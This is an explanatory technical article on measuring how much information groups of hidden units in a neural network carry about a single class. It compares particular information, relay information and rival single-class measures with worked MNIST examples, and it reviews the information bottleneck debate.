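# Particular information and relay information: measuring what a group of hidden units carries about one class

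## Hidden units, class labels and the information between them

Particular information and relay information measure where a neural network holds information about a single class of inputs. A network that classifies images passes each image through one or more hidden layers, which are layers of simple computing units between the input and the output label. Particular information is the amount that a chosen group of hidden units carries about whether an image belongs to one class, say the numeral 3. Relay information, which comes from Hintze and Adami's *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), is the amount of class information that goes from input to output through the chosen group and not through the other units of the same layer. Both are measured in bits and use a few definitions from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

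### A network that classifies digits

Hintze and Adami's network is small enough to serve as a running example. Its inputs are images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten numerals with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the network has 784 inputs, each a number between −1 and 1. The inputs feed into 20 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the 784 pixel values by its own 784 weights, adds the products, and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1, to get the unit's activity. Ten output units, one per numeral, do the same with the 20 activities, and the numeral whose output unit has the highest value is the network's decision. Training adjusts the weights until the decisions mostly match the labels. This network reached 96% accuracy after 43 passes through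 the training images.

Twenty hidden units are very few by current standards, but the number suits the task. Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, trained nearly the same network with hidden layers of 10 to 30 units. Accuracy rose with the number of units up to about 20, and less noticeably after that.

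The trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same 20 hidden activities and the same decision. Randomness enters only through the choice of image. Suppose someone draws one of the 60,000 training images at random. The true class C, the joint state Y of the hidden layer and the decision Ĉ all depend on the draw, so each is a random variable, and the probability of a value is its share of the images. Likewise, the probability that C = 3 and Ĉ = 8 is the fraction of images that are 3s and that the network labels 8. C is only the label, so it has ten possible values however varied the handwriting. A list of 20 exact decimals would hardly ever occur twice, so in practice analysts round each activity to one of a few values before they count hidden states.

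### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks. For a variable A with values a,

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a)).

The term log₂ (1/p(a)) is large for rare values and zero for a value that is certain, and entropy is its average. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. The entropy of the outcome is 2 bits. Someone reporting the results of many such races in binary needs at least 2 digits per race on average, and can reach that minimum by using short codes for the favourites and long ones for the outsiders. Eight equally good horses would give 3 bits, the maximum for eight outcomes. The MNIST label has ten classes of nearly equal size, so its entropy is about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32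 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains on average once B is known. Mutual information is the difference that B makes:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) uses the example of two linked coins. Each coin is fair by itself, but together they land heads-heads 40% of the time, tails-tails 40%, and each of the two mixed ways 10%. Before either coin is seen, the first has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the second is seen, the first matches it with probability 0.8, which leaves an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The second coin therefore carries about 0.28 bits about the first. The calculation is the same if a yes/no class replaces one coin and a rounded hidden unit replaces the other.

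Mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and is the same in both directions. It also detects relations that a correlation coefficient misses, because it requires no assumptions about their shape. However, Timme and Lapish stress that it does not provide a model of the relation. If a unit has 0.28 bits of information about the numeral 3, its activation might rise or fall for 3s.

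The mutual information between label and decision, I(C;Ĉ), summarises the network's confusion matrix, the table of how often it assigns each class to examples of each true class. In an untrained network with random weights, the table is fairly uniform and I(C;Ĉ) is low. In a perfect network, all the counts lie on the diagonal and I(C;Ĉ) equals the full 3.32 bits. At 96% accuracy with classes of equal size, I(C;Ĉ) is at least about 2.95 bits. It is lowest when mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong numerals. Real mistakes are more often between numerals that look alike, so the actual value is somewhat higher.

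### Three variables at once

A hidden layer puts a third variable between label and decision, and a group of units within the layer adds more. Conditional mutual information handles the extra variable by holding it fixed:

I(A;B|D) = H(A|D) − H(A|B,D).

The conditional mutual information between A and B given D is the information B adds about A for someone who already knows D. Conditioning can reduce the information two variables share. If three fair coins always land alike, any two share 1 bit, but they share none given the third, because the third already determines both. Conditioning can also increase shared information. Timme and Lapish take two independent fair coins and a third that shows heads exactly when at least one of the others does. The first two share no information on their own, but they share 0.19 bits given the third.

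The chain rule says how such pieces add up. For entropy it reads H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A), and for the information that two units Y₁ and Y₂ carry about the class,

I(C;Y₁,Y₂) = I(C;Y₁) + I(C;Y₂|Y₁).

In words, the pair carries what Y₁ carries plus whatever Y₂ adds to it. This total need not equal the sum of what the two units carry separately, and that causes most of the difficulty in assigning information to groups of units.

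From the chain rule follows the data processing inequality, which says that no amount of computation on a variable can increase the information it holds about something else. For the digit network, write the information that hidden layer and decision jointly hold about the class in two ways:

I(C;Y,Ĉ) = I(C;Y) + I(C;Ĉ|Y) = I(C;Ĉ) + I(C;Y|Ĉ).

The network computes the decision from the hidden state alone, so once Y is known, Ĉ provides no further information about the class, and I(C;Ĉ|Y) = 0. Like every conditional mutual information, I(C;Y|Ĉ) is at least zero, so the chain rule gives I(C;Y) ≥ I(C;Ĉ). Both *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) and Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, point out that the inequality applies at every stage of a layered network. Class information therefore never increases from image to label.

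The information a hidden layer carries about the class limits what an ideal decoder could recover, but the weights that follow may recover less, so it does not measure how useful the layer is. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that has to learn two high-dimensional classes from examples. They prove that, for any finite number of examples, some processing of the input beforehand lowers the classifier's approximate error rate, even though the processing adds no information.

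The last definition is three-way shared information:

I(A;B;D) = I(A;B) − I(A;B|D).

I(A;B;D) is the part of the information between A and B that disappears when D is known, and its value is the same whichever of the three variables is chosen as D. Some authors define it with the opposite sign. For the label C, the decision Ĉ and the whole hidden layer Y, I(C;Ĉ|Y) = 0, so I(C;Ĉ;Y) = I(C;Ĉ). This means that the label and the decision share information only through the hidden layer. Hintze and Adami build their measure on this identity. Strictly, it holds only for the exact activities, because rounding Y discards detail that the output units used.

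Unlike ordinary mutual information, the three-way quantity can be negative. That looks like nonsense until one sees a case.

### COPY and XOR

In one example, the class is a fair bit, 0 or 1, and the hidden layer has two units, each either off (0) or on (1).

In the layer COPY, both units equal the class. Either unit alone determines the class and so carries 1 bit of information about it. The pair carries only that same bit, so Y₁ adds no information about the class once Y₂ is known.

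In the layer XOR, Y₁ is a fair random bit independent of the class, and Y₂ is the exclusive or of Y₁ and the class, so Y₂ is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The four combinations of Y₁ and the class are equally likely. The two units are 00 or 11 when the class is 0, and 01 or 10 when it is 1. Either unit alone gives no information about the class. For example, if Y₂ = 1, the class is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both units together determine the class, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

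| Information in bits | COPY | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ alone about the class | 1 | 0 |
| Y₂ alone about the class | 1 | 0 |
| Y₁ and Y₂ together about the class | 1 | 1 |
| Y₁ about the class, given Y₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way information I(C;Y₁;Y₂) | +1 | −1 |

A plus sign in the bottom row means that the units overlap, and a minus sign means that they complete each other. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call the overlap redundancy and the completion synergy, and they object to the three-way quantity because it mixes the two. Suppose, for example, that the class consists of two independent bits, and that two larger groups of units hold one bit in the COPY manner and the other in the XOR manner. The +1 and the −1 cancel, so the three-way quantity is zero even though the layer has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

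A trained network has no source of random bits, but the random bit in XOR could be any feature of the image that is unrelated to the class, such as the thickness of the pen stroke. The XOR pattern can also arise without being designed. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, used simulated evolution to produce small networks that had to repeat earlier inputs after a delay. In one network, two memory units each carried no information about a certain output, but together they predicted it perfectly. The paper calls such information encrypted, by analogy with a one-time pad, a cipher in which the message is unreadable without a key as long as the message itself.

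### Which units carry the 3?

These measures are meant to identify which of the 20 hidden units carry the information that an image is a 3. A unit's position in its layer doesn't help, because shuffling the units along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Testing the units one at a time isn't enough either. Reading single units would miss the information in XOR, and deleting single units would miss it in COPY, where the other unit still has the whole bit. The search therefore has to cover groups of units, and 20 units form more than a million groups.

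The question goes back to work on simulated agents. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012; journal version 2013), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami evolved networks of 16 nodes to steer an agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so it could rarely tell a block's size from a single reading and needed memory. They defined representation as R = I(E;M|S), the information that the network's internal states M hold about the environment E beyond what the sensors S show at that moment. They then split the environment into four yes/no concepts, including whether the block is large and whether it is moving left, and measured R for each concept in each node. Some nodes mainly represented one concept and others represented several, but the concepts were mostly "smeared" over a number of nodes.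 They remarked that finding the combination of nodes that best represents a concept would require searching all the ways of dividing up the network.

The later measures keep the yes/no concept and the search for a group, but they could not keep the conditioning on the sensors. In the digit network, the image completely determines the hidden state, so once the image is given, the hidden layer provides no further information about the class, and R would be zero for every group of units. Hintze and Adami condition on the rest of the hidden layer instead.

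They call the single-class version of relay information "particular relay information". "Particular information", meaning the plain mutual information between a group of units and a yes/no class, is not a standard term, so searching for it will turn up little. Neuroscientists with a similar aim usually use the term "stimulus-specific information", but it covers several quantities. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* compares four definitions and finds that none keeps all the mathematical properties of mutual information.

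## Measuring information about a single class

The exact definition of particular information uses a class indicator Z_i, which is 1 if an image belongs to class i and 0 if it belongs to any other class. For a subset of units Y_S, the particular information about class i is

I(Z_i;Y_S) = H(Z_i) − H(Z_i|Y_S).

Anyone who knows the label also knows the indicator, so particular information can never exceed the subset information I(C;Y_S), which is what the same units carry about the whole label. The chain rule gives the difference:

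I(C;Y_S) = I(Z_i;Y_S) + p(not i) · I(C;Y_S | not i).

Here p(not i) is the share of images outside class i. The factor after it is the information about which of the other classes an image belongs to, measured on those images alone. Suppose the ten numerals are equally common and a unit fires (its rounded activity is 1) for every odd numeral and no even one. The unit carries 1 bit about the label. Only about 0.11 bits of this concern whether the image is a 3, and the other 0.89 bits help distinguish the remaining nine numerals from each other.

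### One class against the rest

Written out over the two values of the indicator and the codewords y of the group, the definition becomes

I(Z_i;Y_S) = p(i) Σ p(y|i) log₂ [p(y|i)/p(y)] + p(not i) Σ p(y|not i) log₂ [p(y|not i)/p(y)],

where both sums run over y. Each sum compares the frequencies of the codewords on one side of the split with their frequencies among all images. Michele Bezzi's comparison of four single-stimulus measures, *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, has this formula as its fourth entry, with a stimulus in place of the class and a neuron's response in place of the codeword. Bezzi and colleagues had proposed it in 2002 for neurons of the hippocampus, some of which fire only when an animal is at a certain place.

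*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) applies the same calculation to single units of a spiking network, in which units send brief pulses instead of continuous activities. The network classifies small photographs from CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, and each unit can fire up to four times per image. The study computes the mutual information between a unit's pulse count and the label, and then between the count and each of the 100 class indicators, which gives each unit a profile with one value per class.

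The formula merges all the other classes into one, so the result depends on what that merged class contains. A unit that fires for every 3 and every 8 carries 0.27 bits about whether an image is a 3 when all ten numerals are present, but would carry none in a collection of only 3s and 8s. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that the choice of stimuli largely determines the values of all measures of this family.

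### Three rival measures

Mutual information is an average over classes, so it can be split into one contribution per class. This can be done in more than one way, because several formulas give the same average but different contributions from each class.

Robert Fano's measure of 1961, the specific surprise, is

Surprise(i) = Σ p(y|i) log₂ [p(y|i)/p(y)].

Surprise is the first sum in the formula for particular information, without its weight p(i). It is large when class i produces codewords that other classes rarely produce. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(y|i)/p(y) equals p(i|y)/p(i), so surprise is also the average increase in the log probability of class i after seeing the codeword for an image of that class. Williams and Beer base their measure of redundancy on surprise, and the KL selectivity index is the largest surprise over all classes.

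Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister proposed a different term in 1999, the entropy reduction:

Entropy reduction(i) = H(Y_S) − H(Y_S|C = i).

This measure compares the uncertainty about the codeword over all images with the uncertainty within class i. A class scores high if the units respond predictably to its images.

Daniel Butts (2003) combined the two directions. For each codeword, one can work out how much it reduces the uncertainty about the whole label. Butts's measure averages these reductions over the codewords that class i produces:

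Butts(i) = Σ p(y|i) [H(C) − H(C|Y_S = y)].

The names in this literature are inconsistent. Butts calls this quantity "stimulus-specific information", but Bezzi also uses that term for entropy reduction. "Specific information" means surprise in Williams and Beer and an entropy reduction in Wibral and colleagues. Anyone comparing published values has to check the formulas.

### Two units and ten numerals

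Let the ten numerals be equally common. Unit A fires for every 3 and nothing else, so it fires on a tenth of all images.

Unit A fires with probability 1 when the numeral is 3 and 0.1 overall, so the surprise for the numeral 3 is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The unit's entropy is 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (10/9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. Its entropy is zero within the 3s, where it always fires, so the entropy reduction is 0.469 bits. Firing identifies the label, reducing the uncertainty from 3.32 bits to zero, which makes Butts's measure 3.32 bits. Because Unit A is a copy of the indicator Z₃, its particular information is the entropy of that indicator, 0.469 bits.

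Unit A is silent for every 7. When it is silent, nine numerals are equally likely, so the probability of a 7 is 1/9. The remaining uncertainty about whether the image is a 7 is 0.503 bits if the unit is silent and zero if it fires. The average is 0.9 × 0.503 = 0.453 bits, so the particular information about 7 is 0.469 − 0.453 = 0.016 bits.

Unit B is an unreliable version of unit A. It fires on half of the 3s, or 5% of all images, and on nothing else.

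| Bits | A, numeral 3 | A, numeral 7 | B, numeral 3 | B, numeral 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.32 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Entropy reduction | 0.469 | 0.469 | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| Butts's measure | 3.32 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.02 |
| Particular information | 0.469 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

Entropy reduction is a poor way to find the unit for 3 here. In unit A, it has the same value for all ten numerals, because the unit's silence for a 7 is as predictable as its firing for a 3. In unit B, the 3 has the lowest value of the ten. The unit's overall entropy is only 0.29 bits, but when shown a 3 it is equally likely to fire or stay silent, which is an entropy of 1 bit, so the entropy reduction for 3 is 0.29 − 1 = −0.71 bits.

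Bezzi finds the same effect in a model of a rat on a straight track with six positions. A neuron fires at about 20 pulses per second at one position, with some variation, and is silent at the other five. Surprise, Butts's measure and the one-versus-rest measure are all highest at the position where the neuron fires. Entropy reduction is lowest there, and can be negative if the firing varies enough.

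Surprise and Butts's measure agree for unit A but not for unit B, because silence contributes to them differently. When unit B misses a 3, its silence misleadingly lowers the probability of a 3 from 10% to 5.3%. This adds a negative term to the surprise: ½ × 3.32 − ½ × 0.93 = 1.20. In Butts's measure, silence adds a small positive term, because it slightly reduces the uncertainty about the label as a whole.

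Particular information also takes account of missed 3s, but it starts from the unit's output. When unit B is silent, there is still that 5.3% chance of a 3, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.283 bits over all images. Unit B therefore carries 0.469 − 0.283 = 0.186 bits. Missing half of the 3s removes 60% of the information, even though unit B never gives a false alarm.

### Why no measure has every property

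Ordinary mutual information is never negative and obeys the chain rule in both of its variables. A single-class measure should ideally keep these properties, and its average over the classes, weighted by their frequency, should equal the mutual information. Bezzi's comparison, translated to units and classes, is as follows.

| | Never negative | Chain rule over units | Chain rule over class features | Averages to I(C;Y_S) |
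|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropy reduction | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Butts's measure | no | yes | no | yes |
| Particular information | yes | yes | only in part | no |

All four measures obey the chain rule over units. Adding a unit to a group never lowers the group's surprise or particular information, but it can lower the entropy reduction.

The chain rule over class features is harder to satisfy. It applies when someone learns the class in steps, for example first that the numeral is odd and then that it is a 3. Suppose a unit fires for every 1, 5, 7 and 9, for half of the 3s and half of the 2s, and for no other images. The chance that the unit fires is 50% over all images. It rises to 90% once we learn that the numeral is odd, and falls back to 50% once we learn that the numeral is a 3.

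The two steps together leave the forecast unchanged, so a measure that adds across steps must give them a total of zero. Entropy reduction does, giving +0.53 bits for the step to "odd" and −0.53 bits for the step to "3". Surprise cannot be negative. It gives 0.53 bits for the step to "odd" and 0.74 bits for the step to "3", a total of 1.27 bits, although the surprise of "3" in a single step is zero. Wibral and colleagues make this argument for two successive responses of a neuron. An observer who changes a belief and then changes it back has learned nothing overall, even though both changes were surprising.

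Williams and Beer report that DeWeese and Meister proved two uniqueness results. Surprise is the only way to split mutual information into parts that are never negative, and entropy reduction is the only additive way. These are different quantities, so no split has both properties.

Butts's measure has neither of them, and the argument for it is that it ranks stimuli sensibly. In the slides of a talk at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), *Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory*, Butts uses a case with two stimuli and two responses. Stimulus 1 occurs three quarters of the time and stimulus 2 one quarter. One response occurs only with stimulus 1. Stimulus 2 always produces the other response, which leaves the two stimuli equally likely. Butts argues that stimulus 1 is better encoded, since it often leads to a response that identifies it. Entropy reduction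 gives the opposite order, with 0.08 bits for stimulus 1 and 1 bit for stimulus 2. Butts's measure gives 0.48 bits for stimulus 1 and −0.19 bits for stimulus 2. The negative value arises because the ambiguous response turns three-to-one odds into even odds, which increases the uncertainty.

Butts's measure can be negative only if the image classes differ in size. If all classes are equally common, the uncertainty about the label starts at its maximum, so no codeword can raise it.

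Particular information does not help in Butts's example. With only two classes, "is it stimulus 1?" and "is it stimulus 2?" are the same question, so both stimuli get 0.31 bits.

Particular information is an ordinary mutual information about a different variable for each class. The uniqueness results do not apply to it because it is not a split of the mutual information. Bohm and colleagues, from Adami's group, call "specific information", as used in work on redundancy, questionable because it is not additive. That objection applies to surprise, not to particular information. Their tables for evolved networks contain ordinary mutual information between sets of nodes and chosen features, and if the feature is a class indicator, each entry is a value of particular information.

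The table entry is "only in part" because the chain rule holds for a pair of indicators, but not for information about a single class. For 3 and 7, the rule gives I(Z₃,Z₇;Y_S) = I(Z₃;Y_S) + I(Z₇;Y_S|Z₃). The pair divides the images into 3s, 7s and the rest, so the total no longer concerns one class against all others.

Merging the other classes can make two units that work independently look synergistic. Suppose one unit fires for 3s and 8s, and another fires for odd numerals. They carry 0.72 bits and 1 bit about the label, and together exactly 1.72 bits, so each contributes separate information. About whether the numeral is a 3, they carry 0.27 and 0.11 bits separately, but 0.469 bits together. The extra 0.09 bits look like synergy between the units, but they arise because whether a numeral is a 3 depends on both features at once.

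Bezzi reports a similar mismatch in a second rat model, where the neuron's firing rate and the timing of its pulses signal separate aspects of position. Bezzi calls this code redundant according to the one-versus-rest measure, but that seems to have the sign wrong. With the model's twelve positions, rate carries roughly 0.25 bits about one location inside the neuron's field and timing carries 0.09. Together they carry 0.41 bits, which is more than their sum and so again indicates synergy.

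### Ten ceilings and one label

Particular information about class i cannot exceed H(Z_i), the entropy of the yes/no question of whether an input belongs to class i. For one of ten equally common classes, this maximum is 0.469 bits. Unit A reaches it alone, and so does any group of units that separates 3s from all other numerals without error.

A layer that identified every numeral perfectly would reach the ceiling for all ten. The ten values would sum to 4.69 bits, although the label has only 3.32 bits of entropy. The sum is larger because the indicators share information. An image that is a 3 cannot be a 7, so knowing whether an image is a 3 gives some information about whether it is a 7. The mutual information between Z₃ and Z₇ is 0.016 bits. Unit A is a copy of Z₃, so it has this same value for the numeral 7.

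The overlap disappears if one asks the ten questions in order and counts only the information each answer adds. The answer to "Is it a 0?" gives 0.469 bits, and the answer to "Is it a 1?" adds 0.453. The additions keep shrinking until the ninth answer adds 0.2 bits and the tenth adds nothing, because nine answers already determine the label. The total is 3.32 bits. Hintze and Adami can therefore treat the ten indicators, taken jointly, as equivalent to the class label, even though their separate entropies sum to more.

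For any group of units, the particular information summed over classes is at least as large as the subset information. This is because, in the one-versus-rest formula, each value is p(i) times the surprise plus a second term that is never negative, and the first terms alone sum to I(C;Y_S). For unit A, the ten values sum to 0.61 bits, against 0.469 bits of subset information. The particular information about 3 divided by the subset information is therefore not the 3's share. In a perfect layer, each numeral would get 14%, and the ten shares would sum to 141%. Shares that sum to 100% use p(i) times the surprise instead, which is 0.332 bits per numeral in the perfect layer.

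### Rare classes

The ceiling falls quickly as a class becomes rare. It is 0.081 bits for one of 100 equally common classes and 0.011 bits for one of 1,000. A unit with 0.08 bits about a class would therefore be a nearly perfect detector in the CIFAR-100 network but a weak one in the digit network. Raw bits can be compared across groups of units for the same class, but not across classes of different frequency.

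One remedy is to divide each value by its maximum, the entropy of the feature, which Bohm and colleagues offer as an option for their tables. For the numeral 3, unit A then scores 1 and unit B scores 0.40. *ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool for inspecting networks, similarly uses a normalised mutual information between 0 and 1 to measure how strongly a unit's activity depends on a yes/no concept.

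Another remedy is to use ranks. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for units that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables. The tables described emergency patients, and the concepts were diagnostic codes, many of which are presumably rare. Knauer and Rodner computed the mutual information between each code and each of the model's 2,304 units. A unit's score for a code is the negative logarithm of the fraction of units that have at least as much information about the code as it does. The ceiling for a given code is the same for all units, so it does not affect the score. A unit's selectivity for a code is its score for that code divided by the sum of its scores for all codes.

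Most units were neither informative nor selective. The best was a unit in the last layer with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations. Its score of 6.13 corresponds to fifth place among the 2,304 units. The best pairs were statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks, and Knauer and Rodner concede that ranking reduces statistical power. Ranking also discards magnitude, so the top unit for a code gets the maximum score even if it carries hardly any information.

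Rarity also brings the measures closer together, but only to a limited extent. Bezzi shows that for a rare class the one-versus-rest value is approximately p(i) times the surprise, with an error of the order of p(i)². If every class is rare, these values should sum to roughly the mutual information. This approximation works for units that respond to many classes. For example, with 100 equally likely classes and a unit that fires for 50 of them, the sum is 1.007 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit.

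The approximation fails for good detectors because it assumes that a rare class remains improbable once the codeword is known, and a good detector's codeword can make that class probable. If a layer identified all 100 classes perfectly, its per-class values would sum to 8.08 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for the label. This gap widens slightly as the number of classes grows, approaching 1.44 bits.

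### Choosing between the measures

Particular information is the natural choice for finding the units that distinguish 3s from everything else. Its maximum is the same for all candidate groups, a group never scores lower than a smaller group inside it, and every method for estimating mutual information applies without change. However, it does not show whether a group is specific to 3s. A layer that perfectly encodes all ten numerals scores as high as unit A, so showing specificity also requires the values for the other nine numerals.

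Surprise is better for dividing a group's total information among the classes, because the weighted parts are never negative and sum to that total. Entropy reduction suits the reverse problem of predicting a unit's activity from the class. It would correctly show that unit B's response to a 3 is harder to predict than its response to anything else.

Butts's measure is useful for finding which classes a unit encodes best when the whole set of alternatives matters. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, applied it to model neurons whose average firing rate peaks at one stimulus angle and falls off on both sides. With little noise, the neurons best encoded angles about 37° to either side of the peak, where a small change of angle changes the firing rate most. With four times the noise, they best encoded the peak angle itself, because only very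 high rates still stood out from the background. The two other information measures they tried showed the same shift. A neuron's firing is therefore not always most informative about the stimulus that makes it fire most.

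## How a group of units differs from the whole layer

Many studies of deep networks measure only the information that a whole layer carries about the class, I(C;Y). This is an upper limit on what any group of units in the layer can carry, but it does not show which units carry the information. In a network without internal noise, even the total is hard to interpret.

### The information bottleneck

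Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each hidden layer as one random variable, Y. Invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so two layers can hold the same information "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input". They considered interpreting a single neuron practically meaningless, and instead measured each layer's information about the class, I(C;Y), and about the input, I(X;Y). They called the chart with these two axes the information plane. Each layer traces a path across it during training.

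The theory behind the chart is the information bottleneck, which Tishby and others had proposed in 1999. According to this theory, a good representation minimises

I(X;Y) − β I(C;Y),

where β sets the value of a bit about the class relative to a bit about the input. The layer should keep whatever helps to predict the label and discard the rest, such as the thickness of the pen stroke.

The test network had 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns), a yes/no label, and up to seven layers that narrowed from 12 tanh units to 2. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's activity into one of 30 equal intervals and repeated the training from 50 random starting points. The layers' information about the label rose during a short first phase, and their information about the input fell during a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression and argued that it largely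 explained the network's success on new data. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples.

### What the critics found

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers compressed with tanh but not with ReLU.

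A single unit is enough to explain the difference. When a tanh unit's weight is small, its activities cluster near zero and fall into few intervals. As the weight grows, the activities spread out and the measured information about the input rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly all the activities are close to −1 or 1 and fall into two intervals, so the information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's activity has no upper limit, and its information keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. Some networks did well on new data without compressing.

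A more basic problem is that an exact whole-layer value cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains in detail that in a deterministic tanh network, the true value of I(X;Y) is infinite if the inputs are continuous, and constant if they come from a finite collection. In the digit network, different images produce different lists of 20 exact activities for practically any choice of weights, so I(X;Y) is log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits before, during and after training. Because the exact activities identify the image, and each image has only one label, I(C;Y) is 3.32 bits even with random weights. Rounding the activities makes the value change during training, but how it changes depends on the rounding.

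Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a little random noise to every hidden activity as part of the network's normal operation, which makes I(X;Y) finite and sensitive to the weights. A network for MNIST made about 50 errors with or without the noise. In the noisy networks, I(X;Y) fell when images of the same class moved closer together in the space of hidden activities. The rounded values from deterministic networks followed the same clustering. The earlier experiments had therefore detected this clustering, not a loss of information.

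Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 studies. Six found compression, five found none, and nine had inconsistent results. Geiger argued that charts made with different estimators are not comparable, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance was more convincing than the evidence for one.

Some of the published values were impossible. One study reported 96.93% accuracy on MNIST but about 1 bit of information between the last layer and the label, although accuracy that high requires about 3 bits. Another study estimated more information about the input in the fourth hidden layer than in the third. By the data processing inequality, the true information cannot increase from one layer to the next. The estimate could rise because the third layer had 2 units and the fourth had 12, so the fourth had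 more possible states after rounding.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the theory can cite several results. The thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists studies that found compression in ReLU networks too. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory so that compression appears with five activation functions. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) uses the spread of activities within each class to derive a bound on the superfluous information in a layer, which fits the clustering account.

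The cleanest recent test is *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026). Its networks have hidden units that can only be 0 or 1, so the information is finite and no one has to choose a rounding. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets and relied mainly on layers of at most ten units, since 10,000 images are too few to estimate the entropy of much wider layers. Most networks compressed, many of them by a quarter or more, but the rank correlation between I(X;Y) and accuracy ranged from −0.76 in one group of networks to +0.86 in another. I(X;Y) falls both when a layer discards irrelevant detail and when it stops being informative about anything, so compression is not a reliable sign of quality.

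For this purpose, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced Shannon information with a measure of how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In seven of the nine image classifiers they tested, the share of variance that the decoder recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, not counting layers whose filters cover a single position. They accept that the value depends on the decoder, but it can differ between two layers that have the same Shannon information.

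One result about whole layers survives all this: as Geiger stresses, class information in a layer is necessary for accurate decisions but not sufficient.

### Why the total does not divide among the units

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat the layer as one variable because invertible changes to the layer leave its total information unchanged. The same invariance makes the total useless for finding groups. Suppose we replace Y₂ in the layer XOR with the exclusive or of the two units, which is the class itself. The change is invertible, so the whole layer still has 1 bit about the class. But neither unit alone had any information about the class before the change, and now one unit has the whole bit.

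For two units, the total expands to

I(C;Y₁,Y₂) = I(C;Y₁) + I(C;Y₂) − I(C;Y₁;Y₂).

In COPY this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because the single-unit values count the same bit twice. In XOR it is 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, because neither unit carries the bit on its own. With three units, the expansion adds the three single-unit terms, subtracts the three pair terms, and adds the term for all three units. With 20 units it has 1,048,575 terms, one for every group.

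The chain rule gives a shorter sum, but each unit's share depends on the order of the units. The first unit gets the whole bit in COPY, while the last unit gets it in XOR. Averaging over both orders gives every unit half a bit in both layers, so the averages don't distinguish COPY from XOR.

### How single units can gain information with depth

By the data processing inequality, the information a whole layer carries about the class cannot increase from one layer to the next. A single unit can carry more than any single unit in the previous layer because it takes input from many of them, but it cannot carry more than that whole layer does.

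In the XOR example, suppose the next layer has two units: one fires if at least one of Y₁ and Y₂ is on, and the other fires only if both are. Each carries 0.31 bits about the class. A third layer has a single unit that fires when the first of these is on and the second is off, so its output equals the class. The best single unit therefore carries 0 bits in the first layer, 0.31 in the second and 1 in the third, while the whole layer carries 1 bit in all three.

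Deeper layers make the information easier to read without adding any. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Alain and Bengio observed something similar in trained image networks, where a simple linear classifier separates the classes better when it reads from a deeper layer.

### Fragmentation: every subset against every feature

Bohm and colleagues address the problem by measuring every group of units. Their information fragmentation matrices are tables of mutual information, with a row for each feature to predict and a column for each non-empty subset of units.

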